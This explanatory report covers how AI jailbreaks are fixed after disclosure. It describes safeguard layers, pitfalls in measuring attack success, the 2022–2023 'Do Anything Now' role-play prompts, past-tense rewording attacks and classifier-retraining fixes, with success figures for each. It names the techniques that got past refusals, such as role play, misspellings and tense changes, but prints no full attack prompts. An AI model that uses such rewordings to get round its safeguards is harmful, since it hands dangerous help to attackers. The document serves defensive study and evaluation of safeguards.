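# What happens to an AI jailbreak after it is disclosed: fixes, regressions and copies that are never fixed

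## What a jailbreak is and where a fix can be made

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. The models discussed here are large language models, which power chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude. They answer written requests and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer. They have learned enough chemistry, biology and programming to help someone make a poison or break into a computer system, so the companies that develop them try to make them refuse some requests. Users have looked for ways around those refusals since the early chat services.

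MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, uses the word "jailbreak" more broadly, to include changes to a model's safety mechanisms or to its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, use it only for prompting. The distinction is useful because someone who can edit the weights doesn't need clever wording, and training a model to resist such wording doesn't stop them.

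Developers rely mainly on two safeguards. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it declines certain requests. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them. Developers also restrict who may use the model and review what people did with it, on the theory that an attacker has to beat several imperfect defenses instead of one. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring as safeguards for its Claude Fable 5 model.

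Neither company claims that the layers together stop every jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says full robustness is probably impossible, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, says some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model of this type. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the team had broken every model it had tried, but that one took about ten minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Developers therefore have to plan for jailbreaks to be disclosed, and it matters a lot which layer they change afterwards.

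### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak gets a model to comply with a few forbidden requests, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of them. The difference matters because serious harm rarely comes from one answer. OpenAI reasons that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it is less concerned about a single response that gets past one layer of safeguards than about a method the attacker can reuse.

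Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper, uses the term for a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in one domain, such as chemical and biological weapons. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a policy note from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses it for the same added text working on many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. A technique that worked on six of eight questions about pathogens and nothing else would be universal under the first definition and a doubtful case under the second. An announcement that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless it includes the definition they used.

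Anthropic also calls some jailbreaks minor. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to make them more likely to catch the harmful ones, and calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets only requests in this margin past the classifier. The classifier has technically failed, but the user has obtained only something very unlikely to do harm.

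A model doesn't always keep its full ability when a jailbreak gets past its safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, GPQA Diamond, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Under two jailbreaks that scatter the request and disguise the answer, the score fell to 32.3% and 49%. That loss would matter to an attacker who needs correct chemistry. But the gap between the two jailbreaks' scores is worrying because it suggests that somebody can find a jailbreak that reduces the model's ability even less.

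### One model, five copies

A fix can reach some copies of a model and miss others, which is easy to overlook when people just say "the model". For example, the developer of an invented model called Alder finished one set of weights in March and another in September. Each is a model version, meaning a fixed set of trained weights released under a name or date. People can access these versions in five ways.

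The developer's own chat app runs the September version, and the developer will move it to newer ones without asking users. The developer also sells access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model, and customers can choose either version by date. A hospital built its appointment software on the March version and still calls that version, because its staff tested the software against it and a newer one may answer differently. A dated version that a customer keeps calling after newer ones are out is called a pinned version. A cloud company runs a copy of the March version on its own machines, with its own settings, and sells access to it. The developer also posted the March weights on the web, which makes the March version an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

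A deployment is a model version together with the filters, settings and host through which people reach it. Alder has two versions. It has four deployments that somebody could list, plus an unknown number that people have set up from the download.

Deployments of one model can differ widely in their safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Safeguards can also differ by interface. OpenAI runs a monitor on GPT-6 Astra that looks for actions outside what the user asked for, a different problem from jailbreaks, but does not apply it to requests made through its Chat Completions API.

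### One request, step by step

Suppose a user of Alder's chat app sends a forbidden request wrapped in a jailbreak. A typical service could stop the request, or at least detect it, at six points.

The earliest point at which a fix can be made is the user's account, where a service can treat users differently before it looks at what they typed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, and vetted security researchers can apply for a looser one. When people use the model through another company's app, that company can include an identifier for each user with its requests, which lets OpenAI act against one user without affecting the app's other customers.

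Next, an input classifier reads the request. Developers often split this check into two stages to save computation. In the system OpenAI describes, a fast classifier decides only whether the conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model compares it with a detailed list of threats. On Fable 5, the service passes a blocked request to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing it outright.

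If the request gets through, the model receives it together with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever built the app. These come from Alder's developer in the chat app and from the hospital in the appointment software. Both the instructions and the jailbreak that follows them are just text, so whether the model sticks to the instructions depends on how well it has learned in training to rank them above the user's words.

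The model then uses its weights to produce either an answer or a refusal. OpenAI trains refusals of harmful biology requests separately from its classifiers, so that the safeguards are less likely to miss the same jailbreaks.

An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's first system judged the answer without the request, and attackers learned to make the model disguise its answers so that they looked harmless when read alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. Paid testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

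The last step is a review of the logs, which happens too late to stop this answer. Automated systems or staff look for accounts with a pattern of suspicious requests, and the service can restrict or ban those accounts. The review can also uncover a jailbreak that nobody has reported.

| Point | Who can change it | How fast | What it costs | Copies of Alder that the change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
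| Account checks | Whoever runs the service | Hours to days | Some legitimate users lose access or must prove who they are | Chat app and both API versions; the cloud copy if the host adopts the same rules; not the download |
| Input classifier | The developer, or a host with its own | A new threshold in hours, retraining in weeks | Computing on every request; more false refusals | Chat app and both API versions; the cloud copy if the host runs the classifier; not the download |
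| System prompt | Whoever built the app | Minutes to write, longer to test | Little money; side effects on harmless answers | That one app |
| Model weights | The developer; for a download, anyone | Weeks to months, as a new version | Training, testing, and customers' work in switching | Only deployments that move to the new version |
| Output classifier | The developer, or a host with its own | As for the input classifier | Computing and delay while the model writes; more false refusals | As for the input classifier |
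| Log review | Whoever keeps the logs | Hours to weeks after the answer | Staff time and some of the users' privacy | Services that keep logs; not the download |

The retraining times rest on two cases that Anthropic has published. The other times are rough orders of magnitude.

### Inside the weights and outside them

Refusal training changes the weights of one version of a model, but a classifier is separate from those weights, so a developer can update it without changing the model. This difference explains much of what happens to a jailbreak after it is disclosed.

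Improvements in refusal training arrive in a new model version. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. A customer who keeps using the same GPT-5.6 Sol weights doesn't benefit from that improvement.

After releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed its safeguards by training classifiers, without needing a new version of the model. In June 2026 it tightened a safeguard by training a new classifier against one reported bypass, which took under three weeks. In August it loosened a safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define what the biology classifier should catch, generated new training data from those rules, and retrained the classifier. Biology questions that the service diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

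Classifiers add computing and can cause harmless requests to be refused. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's system, reported 23.7% more computing per answer and a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on ordinary traffic. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that first system cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The next-generation system reduced the extra computing to roughly 1% and refusals of harmless queries to 0.05%, mainly by screening all traffic with a probe and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model already computes while writing.

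Probes don't change a model's weights, but they depend on them, so they are not entirely outside the model. Activation patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one. A classifier that reads only text takes less work to move to a new model version.

Suppose that in October somebody reports a jailbreak that works on both versions of Alder. The developer retrains its output classifier, and within weeks the chat app and both API versions block the technique, including the hospital's pinned March version. The cloud company's customers have to wait for their host to install the new classifier, if it uses the developer's classifier at all. If the developer had instead trained refusals into a December version, the fix would have reached the chat app but not the hospital. Neither fix changes the downloaded copies. The classifier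 fix covers more deployments, but it doesn't change the March weights, so the jailbreak still works for anyone who can use them without the classifier.

### Attack success rate

Testers usually check whether a fix worked by measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of test attempts that get a forbidden answer, as judged by a stated rule. A good part of this rate depends on the test rather than the model.

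Suppose a tester has 100 requests. Twenty are so mild that Alder answers them every time. On each of the other 80, which are dangerous, the jailbreak gets something other than a refusal on one try in a hundred, and half of those answers contain usable instructions. If the tries are independent and the chance of success on each is p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The same jailbreak on the same model then produces all of these results:

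| Requests in the test | Tries at each | What counts as success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1 | Anything but a refusal | 21% |
| The 80 dangerous ones | 1 | Anything but a refusal | 1% |
| The 80 dangerous ones | 90 | Anything but a refusal | 60% |
| The 80 dangerous ones | 90 | Usable instructions | 36% |

When each request is tried more than once, the figure is strictly the share of requests for which at least one try succeeded, not the share of all tries that succeeded. Published figures use both meanings. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to get 98% for 400 tries, with the chance per try still at 1%.

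Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods had allowed one method 392 tries at each request and the other only one. The first method's success rate was 89% and the second's was 31%. The researchers also took 160 test requests from another study and, without adding a jailbreak, gave each one 50 times to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 31% on a single try. A retest that tries each request only once could therefore pass a fix that a user would defeat by repeating the request.

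Another defect of those 160 requests is that some asked for nothing the AI companies' rules forbid. Of the ten on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. Results also depend on the subject of the requests. Davies reported that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. The choice of attacks matters too, because a developer that tests a new model on attacks designed to beat earlier ones will see a large improvement. On one such set, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of high-risk biology requests and GPT-6 Astra 97.3%. OpenAI says it designed the set to jailbreak earlier models, and it drew half the prompts from an attacker system that it had kept out of Astra's training. It also ran these tests without the classifiers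 that surround the model in service, so the results measure the model version rather than the deployed system.

The rule for judging answers can change the measured success rate as much as the choice of requests can. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges on the same outputs. For the same 520 answers from the model Llama 3, one judge gave a success rate of 1.9%, another gave 7.7%, and a human annotator gave 5.0%. The first judge missed fake news and fake reviews, while the second counted some refusals as successes, mostly refusals of requests about bombs and weapons. With a judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

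Judges' mistakes also add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly marks one refusal in a hundred as a success, then over 90 tries it will report at least one success for 60% of requests, even if the jailbreak no longer works. Mistakes can also distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge with 80% accuracy on each of two systems can report success rates of 46% and 60% when the true rate for both is 50%, because its errors lower the measured rate for one and raise it for the other. A fix that changes how a model phrases its refusals could presumably shift the measured rate even if the true rate stayed the same.

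When a study states its rule for counting jailbreaks, readers can tell what its numbers mean. Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers eight target questions and counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a checklist as the answer of a model without safeguards. A jailbreak that did this on more than five of the questions was a "high-risk vulnerability". The testers found one in 198,000 attempts against the final system, or 0.005 per thousand. This rate is nearly ten thousand times lower than the 4.4% reported for the first generation of classifiers, but the two can't be compared, because the 4.4% is the share of attack prompts that got through, while the newer figure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries.

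### From report to retirement

After disclosure, a jailbreak can pass through six stages, though few pass through all of them and the order varies. For example, a developer may cut off access before reproducing the jailbreak, and some jailbreaks become public without anyone reporting them to the developer.

1. Report. Somebody tells the developer. For Fable 5, Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws.
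2. Reproduction. The developer repeats the attack and tries variants, meaning changed forms that use the same idea in different words or format. OpenAI asks its outside testers for a record of the whole attack so that it can do this. CNAS wants a US government process that would also run the attack on other companies' models and rate its severity before anyone publishes it.
3. Fix. The developer changes something at one or more of the six points, often by retraining a classifier on new examples. The usual word is remediation, which covers whatever the developer does so that the reported jailbreak no longer gives the access it gave. CNAS lists options from patching the one jailbreak, through broader corrections to the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access.
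4. Retest. Testers run the attack and its variants against the changed deployment, and ordinary requests as well, to see how many false refusals the fix has added. What result would entitle a developer to say "fixed" is a question on its own.
5. Next version. New weights come out, and old jailbreaks may work on them again. Such a return, in a later version or deployment, is a regression. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against the model with its safeguards in place and found no material regressions.
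6. Retirement. The developer stops serving an old version, and customers who had pinned it must move. The developer of Alder can do this to the March version on its own API and can ask the cloud company to follow. It has no way to do it to the copies people have downloaded.

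## The "Do Anything Now" prompts of 2022 and 2023

The first jailbreak that the public saw published, fixed and revived was posted on Reddit rather than reported to the developer. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, a 22-year-old student who gave journalists only the name Walker posted a prompt asking the chatbot to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character who didn't have to follow the chatbot's rules. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), ChatGPT speculated in this role about who killed President Kennedy and gave its thoughts on Hitler. Walker told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that the prompt took about an hour and a half of testing. He said that other users were trying to make "evil" versions of the chatbot while he wanted a neutral one, and he thought OpenAI's restrictions blocked some content that they shouldn't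 have.

### Numbered versions

Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. ChatGPT refused certain questions even in character, including questions about covid-19. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI had intervened, but the company declined to comment on DAN to The Washington Post. Its technology chief, Mira Murati, had told the newspaper in December that OpenAI was updating ChatGPT's model every week, so a change aimed at DAN is plausible. But ChatGPT's answers also vary from one try to the next, so a user couldn't tell from two refusals in a row whether OpenAI had blocked the prompt.

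Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the results as numbered versions. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates the first guide to the technique to December 15, 2022, DAN 2.0 to the next day, DAN 3.0 to January 9, 2023, and DAN 5.0 to February 4. Users noticed that certain words made ChatGPT drop the character, and later that asking it to "pretend" was no longer enough. DAN 5.0 added a game in which the character lost points for refusing. Its author soon wrote that it seemed weaker, possibly because of OpenAI, but hadn't confirmed this. By then, Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT* reported, users had released versions 6.0 and 7.0. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* called the result "something like an arms race".

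OpenAI's general method was public. Willison (2023), a software developer and blogger, quoted a March 2023 account in which one chatbot attacked another and OpenAI added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. But the company tended not to discuss how it dealt with particular loopholes. The Reddit posts therefore show that DAN prompts stopped working for some people, but not why.

### 1,405 jailbreak prompts

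Better evidence comes from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study presented at the computer security conference CCS in 2024. It covers prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two published datasets. Of the 15,140 prompts collected, 1,405 (about 9%) are jailbreaks and the rest are ordinary prompts.

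Even the smaller number is a count of attempted jailbreaks, because the researchers identified them mainly by tags that users or websites had attached, which show what a prompt was for but not whether it worked. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly. Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts belonged to amateurs, and 79% shared them only once. But 28 accounts remained active for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, moving on to newer models as they came out.

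Shen and colleagues grouped the 1,405 prompts by similarity of wording and tested five from each of the 11 largest groups. One group consisted of the original DAN prompt and its close variants. They used GPT-4 to write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, from malware to legal advice. Asking each question five times with each of the 55 prompts made 107,250 attempts per model. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and three open-weight models, ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. An attempt succeeded if the response answered the question, and failed if the model refused or only described the topic. ChatGLM also judged the responses, and its labels matched human labels on about 90% of a sample of 400.

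The jailbreak prompts succeeded in an average of 68.5% of attempts on both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch. The highest success rate for a single prompt was 99.8% on GPT-3.5 and 99.9% on GPT-4. Five prompts exceeded 95% on both models.

The averages can mislead because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. On political lobbying, the jailbreak prompts lowered the share of questions it answered from 96.7% to 89.6%. Their effect is clearer on subjects where the model normally refused. They raised the success rate from 0.7% to 63.2% on fraud and from 5.3% to 51.7% on illegal activity, and the most effective prompt reached 100% on both.

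Shen and colleagues also report that the earliest of the five most effective prompts "persisted online for over 240 days". This is how long people could find the text, not how long it worked. The same sentence of the abstract gives the 95% success rate, so the two are easy to confuse. The study tested dated versions of the models through OpenAI's API and didn't follow any prompt day by day in the ChatGPT app, which OpenAI kept updating. A prompt could fail for Reddit users in the app and still succeed almost every time in the researchers' tests.

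### Retests on three dated versions

Shen and colleagues tested change over time directly by running the same questions and prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. They also added 129 prompts drawn at random from the smaller groups. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| GPT-3.5 version | Plain questions | 55 prompts from the large groups, average | Most effective of the 55 | 129 other prompts, average | Most effective of the 129 |
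|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 13 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 6 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The prompts' success rates hardly changed between March and June, although some of the prompts had been public for months by then. In November most of them stopped working, and 39 of the 55 succeeded less than a tenth of the time.

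GPT-3.5 answered as many of the plain questions in November as in March, so it hadn't become stricter about the subjects themselves. But the November version refused even harmless questions, such as what one plus one makes, when the researchers put them inside jailbreak prompts that no longer worked. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard against jailbreak prompts without announcing it. The safeguard evidently reacted to the prompt, whatever question came with it. The researchers couldn't tell from their tests whether it was in the model's weights or in a filter in front of the model, because an API customer sees a refusal either way.

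Three of the 129 prompts from smaller groups, two from Discord and one from a prompt-sharing website, still succeeded more than 80% of the time. They may have survived because OpenAI worked from a collection of widely shared prompts, but this is a guess. A developer that retested only the famous prompts would have missed these three.

### Blocking a text and blocking an idea

The researchers then reworded the prompts by machine-translating them into Chinese and back, asking a language model to rephrase them, and adding random typing errors. For the most effective prompts, errors in 1% of the words raised the success rate on the November version from 47.7% to 51.7%. Errors in 5% of the words raised it to 77.8%, and errors in 10% raised it to 85.7%. Translation raised it to 60.0%, and two ways of rephrasing raised it to 68.7% and 71.4%. On average, the researchers needed fewer than four rewordings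 to beat the original rate of the most effective prompts, and fewer than ten for the prompts in general.

A developer can try to stop the DAN prompt by blocking its text, so that the model or a filter detects that wording and refuses whatever comes with it. It can also block the role-play trick, so that the model refuses a forbidden question no matter which character a user has asked it to play. The November version of GPT-3.5 was closer to blocking the text. If its safeguard had detected the role-play trick, a few misspelled words should have made little difference.

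OpenAI's safeguard must have caught rewordings of many prompts as well as their exact text. Averaged over all the prompts, the best rewording method brought the success rate to only 38.8%, far below the 68.5% of March and still slightly below the rate for plain questions.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and both seem to apply here. One is that a model's abilities and its safety goals can conflict. A model that is good at following instructions will also follow an instruction to play a character without rules. The other is that safety training may not carry over to every kind of input the model can handle. For example, GPT-3.5 can read misspelled English, but if the jailbreak prompts in its refusal training were all spelled correctly, it may not have learned to refuse misspelled ones.

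Blocking the idea can interfere with legitimate use, because role play is a normal use of a chatbot. When Shen and colleagues mapped all their prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts for games and stories. A filter strict enough to catch every DAN-like character would probably also block requests from many novelists and game players.

An output classifier avoids part of this problem because it checks the answer itself, whichever character the model is playing. The study tested one, OpenAI's moderation service, which sorts text into categories such as hate and violence. It reduced the success rate of the most effective prompt on GPT-3.5 from 99.4% to 56.3%. Across all the prompts, however, it lowered the average success rate by only 9.1 percentage points, and two other external filters lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9. One weakness was that harmful advice may contain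 none of the hateful or violent language that the service detects.

OpenAI did not treat prompts like DAN as ordinary software bugs. When it began paying outsiders for reports of security flaws in April 2023, it excluded problems with what its models say, on the grounds that these are not "individual, discrete bugs", as TechTarget reported. A safety reward program that OpenAI opened in 2026 still excludes jailbreaks, though the company runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. The history of DAN supports this reasoning, because each numbered prompt was one of a very large number of wordings that would have worked, whereas a developer can fix a discrete bug and close the report.

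*Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a late-2024 test of several kinds of jailbreak on 17 chatbot services. Staff wrote five prompts of each kind and manually sent each one five times for every goal, such as getting malware or instructions for a crime. DAN prompts succeeded in 7.5% to 9.2% of attempts, depending on the goal. Prompts that gave the model some other role, such as an unethical scientist, succeeded in 48.5% to 69.9%. The services had evidently become good at refusing DAN, but role-play, the technique DAN had made famous, still worked about half the time or more.

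### The old prompts on later models

By 2026, the original prompts made some widely used models less likely to comply with harmful requests. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, gave models 100 harmful requests, with up to five tries at each. When asked plainly, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, complied with 7 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, complied with 5. Inside a DAN prompt, the numbers fell to 0 and 1. With two other role-play prompts from the same period, neither model complied with any request. Luo and Han think this is probably because of safety training against fixed characters. The models were still vulnerable to other jailbreaks. A template that disguises the request as part of another task, with up to 36 tries, worked for 98 of the requests on GPT-4o and 60 on Claude Sonnet 4.

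*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested a pool of fixed templates, including DAN-style role play, on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

Older open-weight models are still vulnerable. In Luo and Han's tests, Meta's Llama 3 answered 57 of the 100 requests when they were combined with the DAN prompt, compared with 16 when they were sent alone. Vicuna, one of the models that Shen and colleagues had tested in 2023, answered 95 with the prompt and 58 without it.

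## Training a fix from examples of a new jailbreak

OpenAI never explained how it stopped the DAN prompts, but two groups of researchers have published experiments in which they trained a fix on examples of a jailbreak and measured how often the jailbreak still worked. One group changed a model's weights, and the other changed a classifier in front of the model.

### Harmful requests in the past tense

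Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025) studied a jailbreak much simpler than DAN in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They asked models how people did something harmful in the past, instead of how to do it. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 20 past-tense versions of each. The attack succeeded on a request if the model gave an unsafe answer to at least one version. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and a rule-based check each judged the answers. The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

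| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 as judge | Past tense, GPT-4 as judge | Past tense, Llama 3 as judge | Past tense, rule-based check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 68% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% |
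| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 79% |

Repeated tries account for only part of the increase. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense version of each request succeeded 57% of the time. The three judges disagreed about the size of the effect, by a factor of two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but all found an increase on every model.

Earlier fixes didn't stop the rewording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared it with an older jailbreak, strings of characters that an automated search had found on the open-weight model Vicuna. With Llama 3 as the judge, each attack succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the newer GPT-4o, the older attack's success rate was only 1%, while the rewording's was 65%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rewording also succeeded on 98 of 100 requests to R2D2, a research model trained specifically to resist such strings.

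Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the cause is that developers' refusal examples contain few requests in the past tense. Refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, perhaps because a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages. But it has to represent past and present differently, so a refusal learned for one may not carry over to the other. The experiments didn't look inside the models to test this hypothesis. Rewording requests in the future tense worked less often, for 61% of requests to GPT-4o and 5% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

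The same gap appeared in a filter outside the model's weights. The input filter for OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The attack succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview when GPT-4 judged the answers, and on 50% when Llama 3 did. Many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much.

### Retraining on 394 examples

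Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data. They used 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. A model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything, so they mixed in ordinary conversations. They used the same 394 refusals in every run and varied only the number of ordinary conversations.

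They measured false refusals with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, and GPT-4 judged the attacks. The numbers of ordinary conversations below are calculated from the proportions they report.

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Ordinary conversations, approximately | Past-tense attack success rate | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | None | 74% | 3% |
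| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were therefore enough to stop the attack on requests that the model hadn't seen in training. Whether 40 would have been enough is unknown, because no smaller number was tested. The increase in false refusals depended on the training mixture. With the largest number of ordinary conversations in the mixture, false refusals doubled to 6%, but the attack still worked on about a quarter of the requests. Stopping the attack completely raised false refusals to at least 22%.

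That refusal rate would be far too high for a chat service, but these harmless requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones, and few real users' requests are. Llama 3 8B refused 19% of the same test requests without any retraining. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off.

The larger limit is that the researchers retested only the past-tense rewording, written by the same model in the same way. The retrained model refused past-tense requests on new subjects, so it hadn't just memorized the training examples. But the experiment can't show whether it would also have refused requests in the future tense, or requests reworded in any other way. As with any refusal training, the fix doesn't change older versions of the model.

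Past-tense requests still worked on some image generators in 2026. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, reworded the requests after each refusal. The paper's headline success rates are 83% for Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and 100% for the open-weight Stable Diffusion XL, though one of its tables gives an average of only 62%. If Google and OpenAI had fixed the problem in their chat models by then, the fix hadn't fully carried over to their image generators.

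The 2024 success rates are a poor guide to current chat models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that a set of jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% across the systems tested. But three recent models, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers with the jailbreaks than without them. A good result on published attacks is weak evidence of how a model will handle new ones.

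### From one example to a thousand

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assumed that some new jailbreak will always get through and asked how much a developer could block after seeing it once. They tested six published jailbreak strategies against three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They placed Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier that reads the user's prompt, in front of each model.

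The loop begins after a jailbreak has worked, because Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can't stop a harmful answer as the model writes it but can detect it later, for example through a slow automated review. The developer then gives one example of the jailbreak to another language model, which summarizes the strategy and writes new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this step "proliferation" and made 1,000 attempts at it for each strategy.

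They then trained the classifier on the 5,000 to 6,000 resulting jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Training can make a classifier block more of everything, which would look like progress on a test of only attacks. To prevent this, they reset the blocking threshold so that the system refused the same share of prompts in the training data as before.

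Finally, they tested the new classifier on fresh requests. After one example of each strategy, the success rate of attacks that used the same strategies in the same form fell by a factor of more than 240, so about 4 of every 1,000 attacks that would have worked before still did. For variants that the classifier hadn't seen, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15, which left about 64 of every 1,000.

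Peng and colleagues call the second group "out-of-distribution", which can make it sound more novel than it was. They trained on all six strategies, and the second group only varied them. One strategy puts the request into code, and its unseen variant used a different code. Another fills the prompt with examples of a model misbehaving, and its variant used more examples. The 15-fold reduction therefore applies to modified versions of known jailbreaks and doesn't estimate the effect on a new kind of attack.

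Most of the improvement came from the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on the single examples repeated many times, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when they used the generated variants. They also tried blocking text patterns that a language model had written from the examples. This worked well on the original form of each attack but noticeably worse on the variants, much as OpenAI's 2023 safeguard caught familiar DAN prompts but missed misspelled ones.

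Peng and colleagues describe the increase in false refusals on WildChat prompts as minimal and show it only on a chart. The test was favorable because the harmless training examples also came from WildChat, which they acknowledge probably helped. Ordinary chat also contains few of the questions that a jailbreak filter is likely to mistake for attacks. The generated data may cause false refusals too. One "jailbreak" in the paper's appendix asks only how to build a warning signal for a community from household items, and a classifier trained on enough such examples will learn to block harmless requests.

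### The loop in use

Anthropic adopted the method and reported results on attacks by people in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It divided about 16,000 prompts from outside testers into two halves by date. After training on variants of the earlier half, its classifier let through 0.53% of the attacks in the later half, down from 11%. This is better evidence than a test on six strategies from the literature, because the testers chose their own methods. But the later testers weren't facing the retrained classifier, so they had no reason to abandon a technique that it would have blocked.

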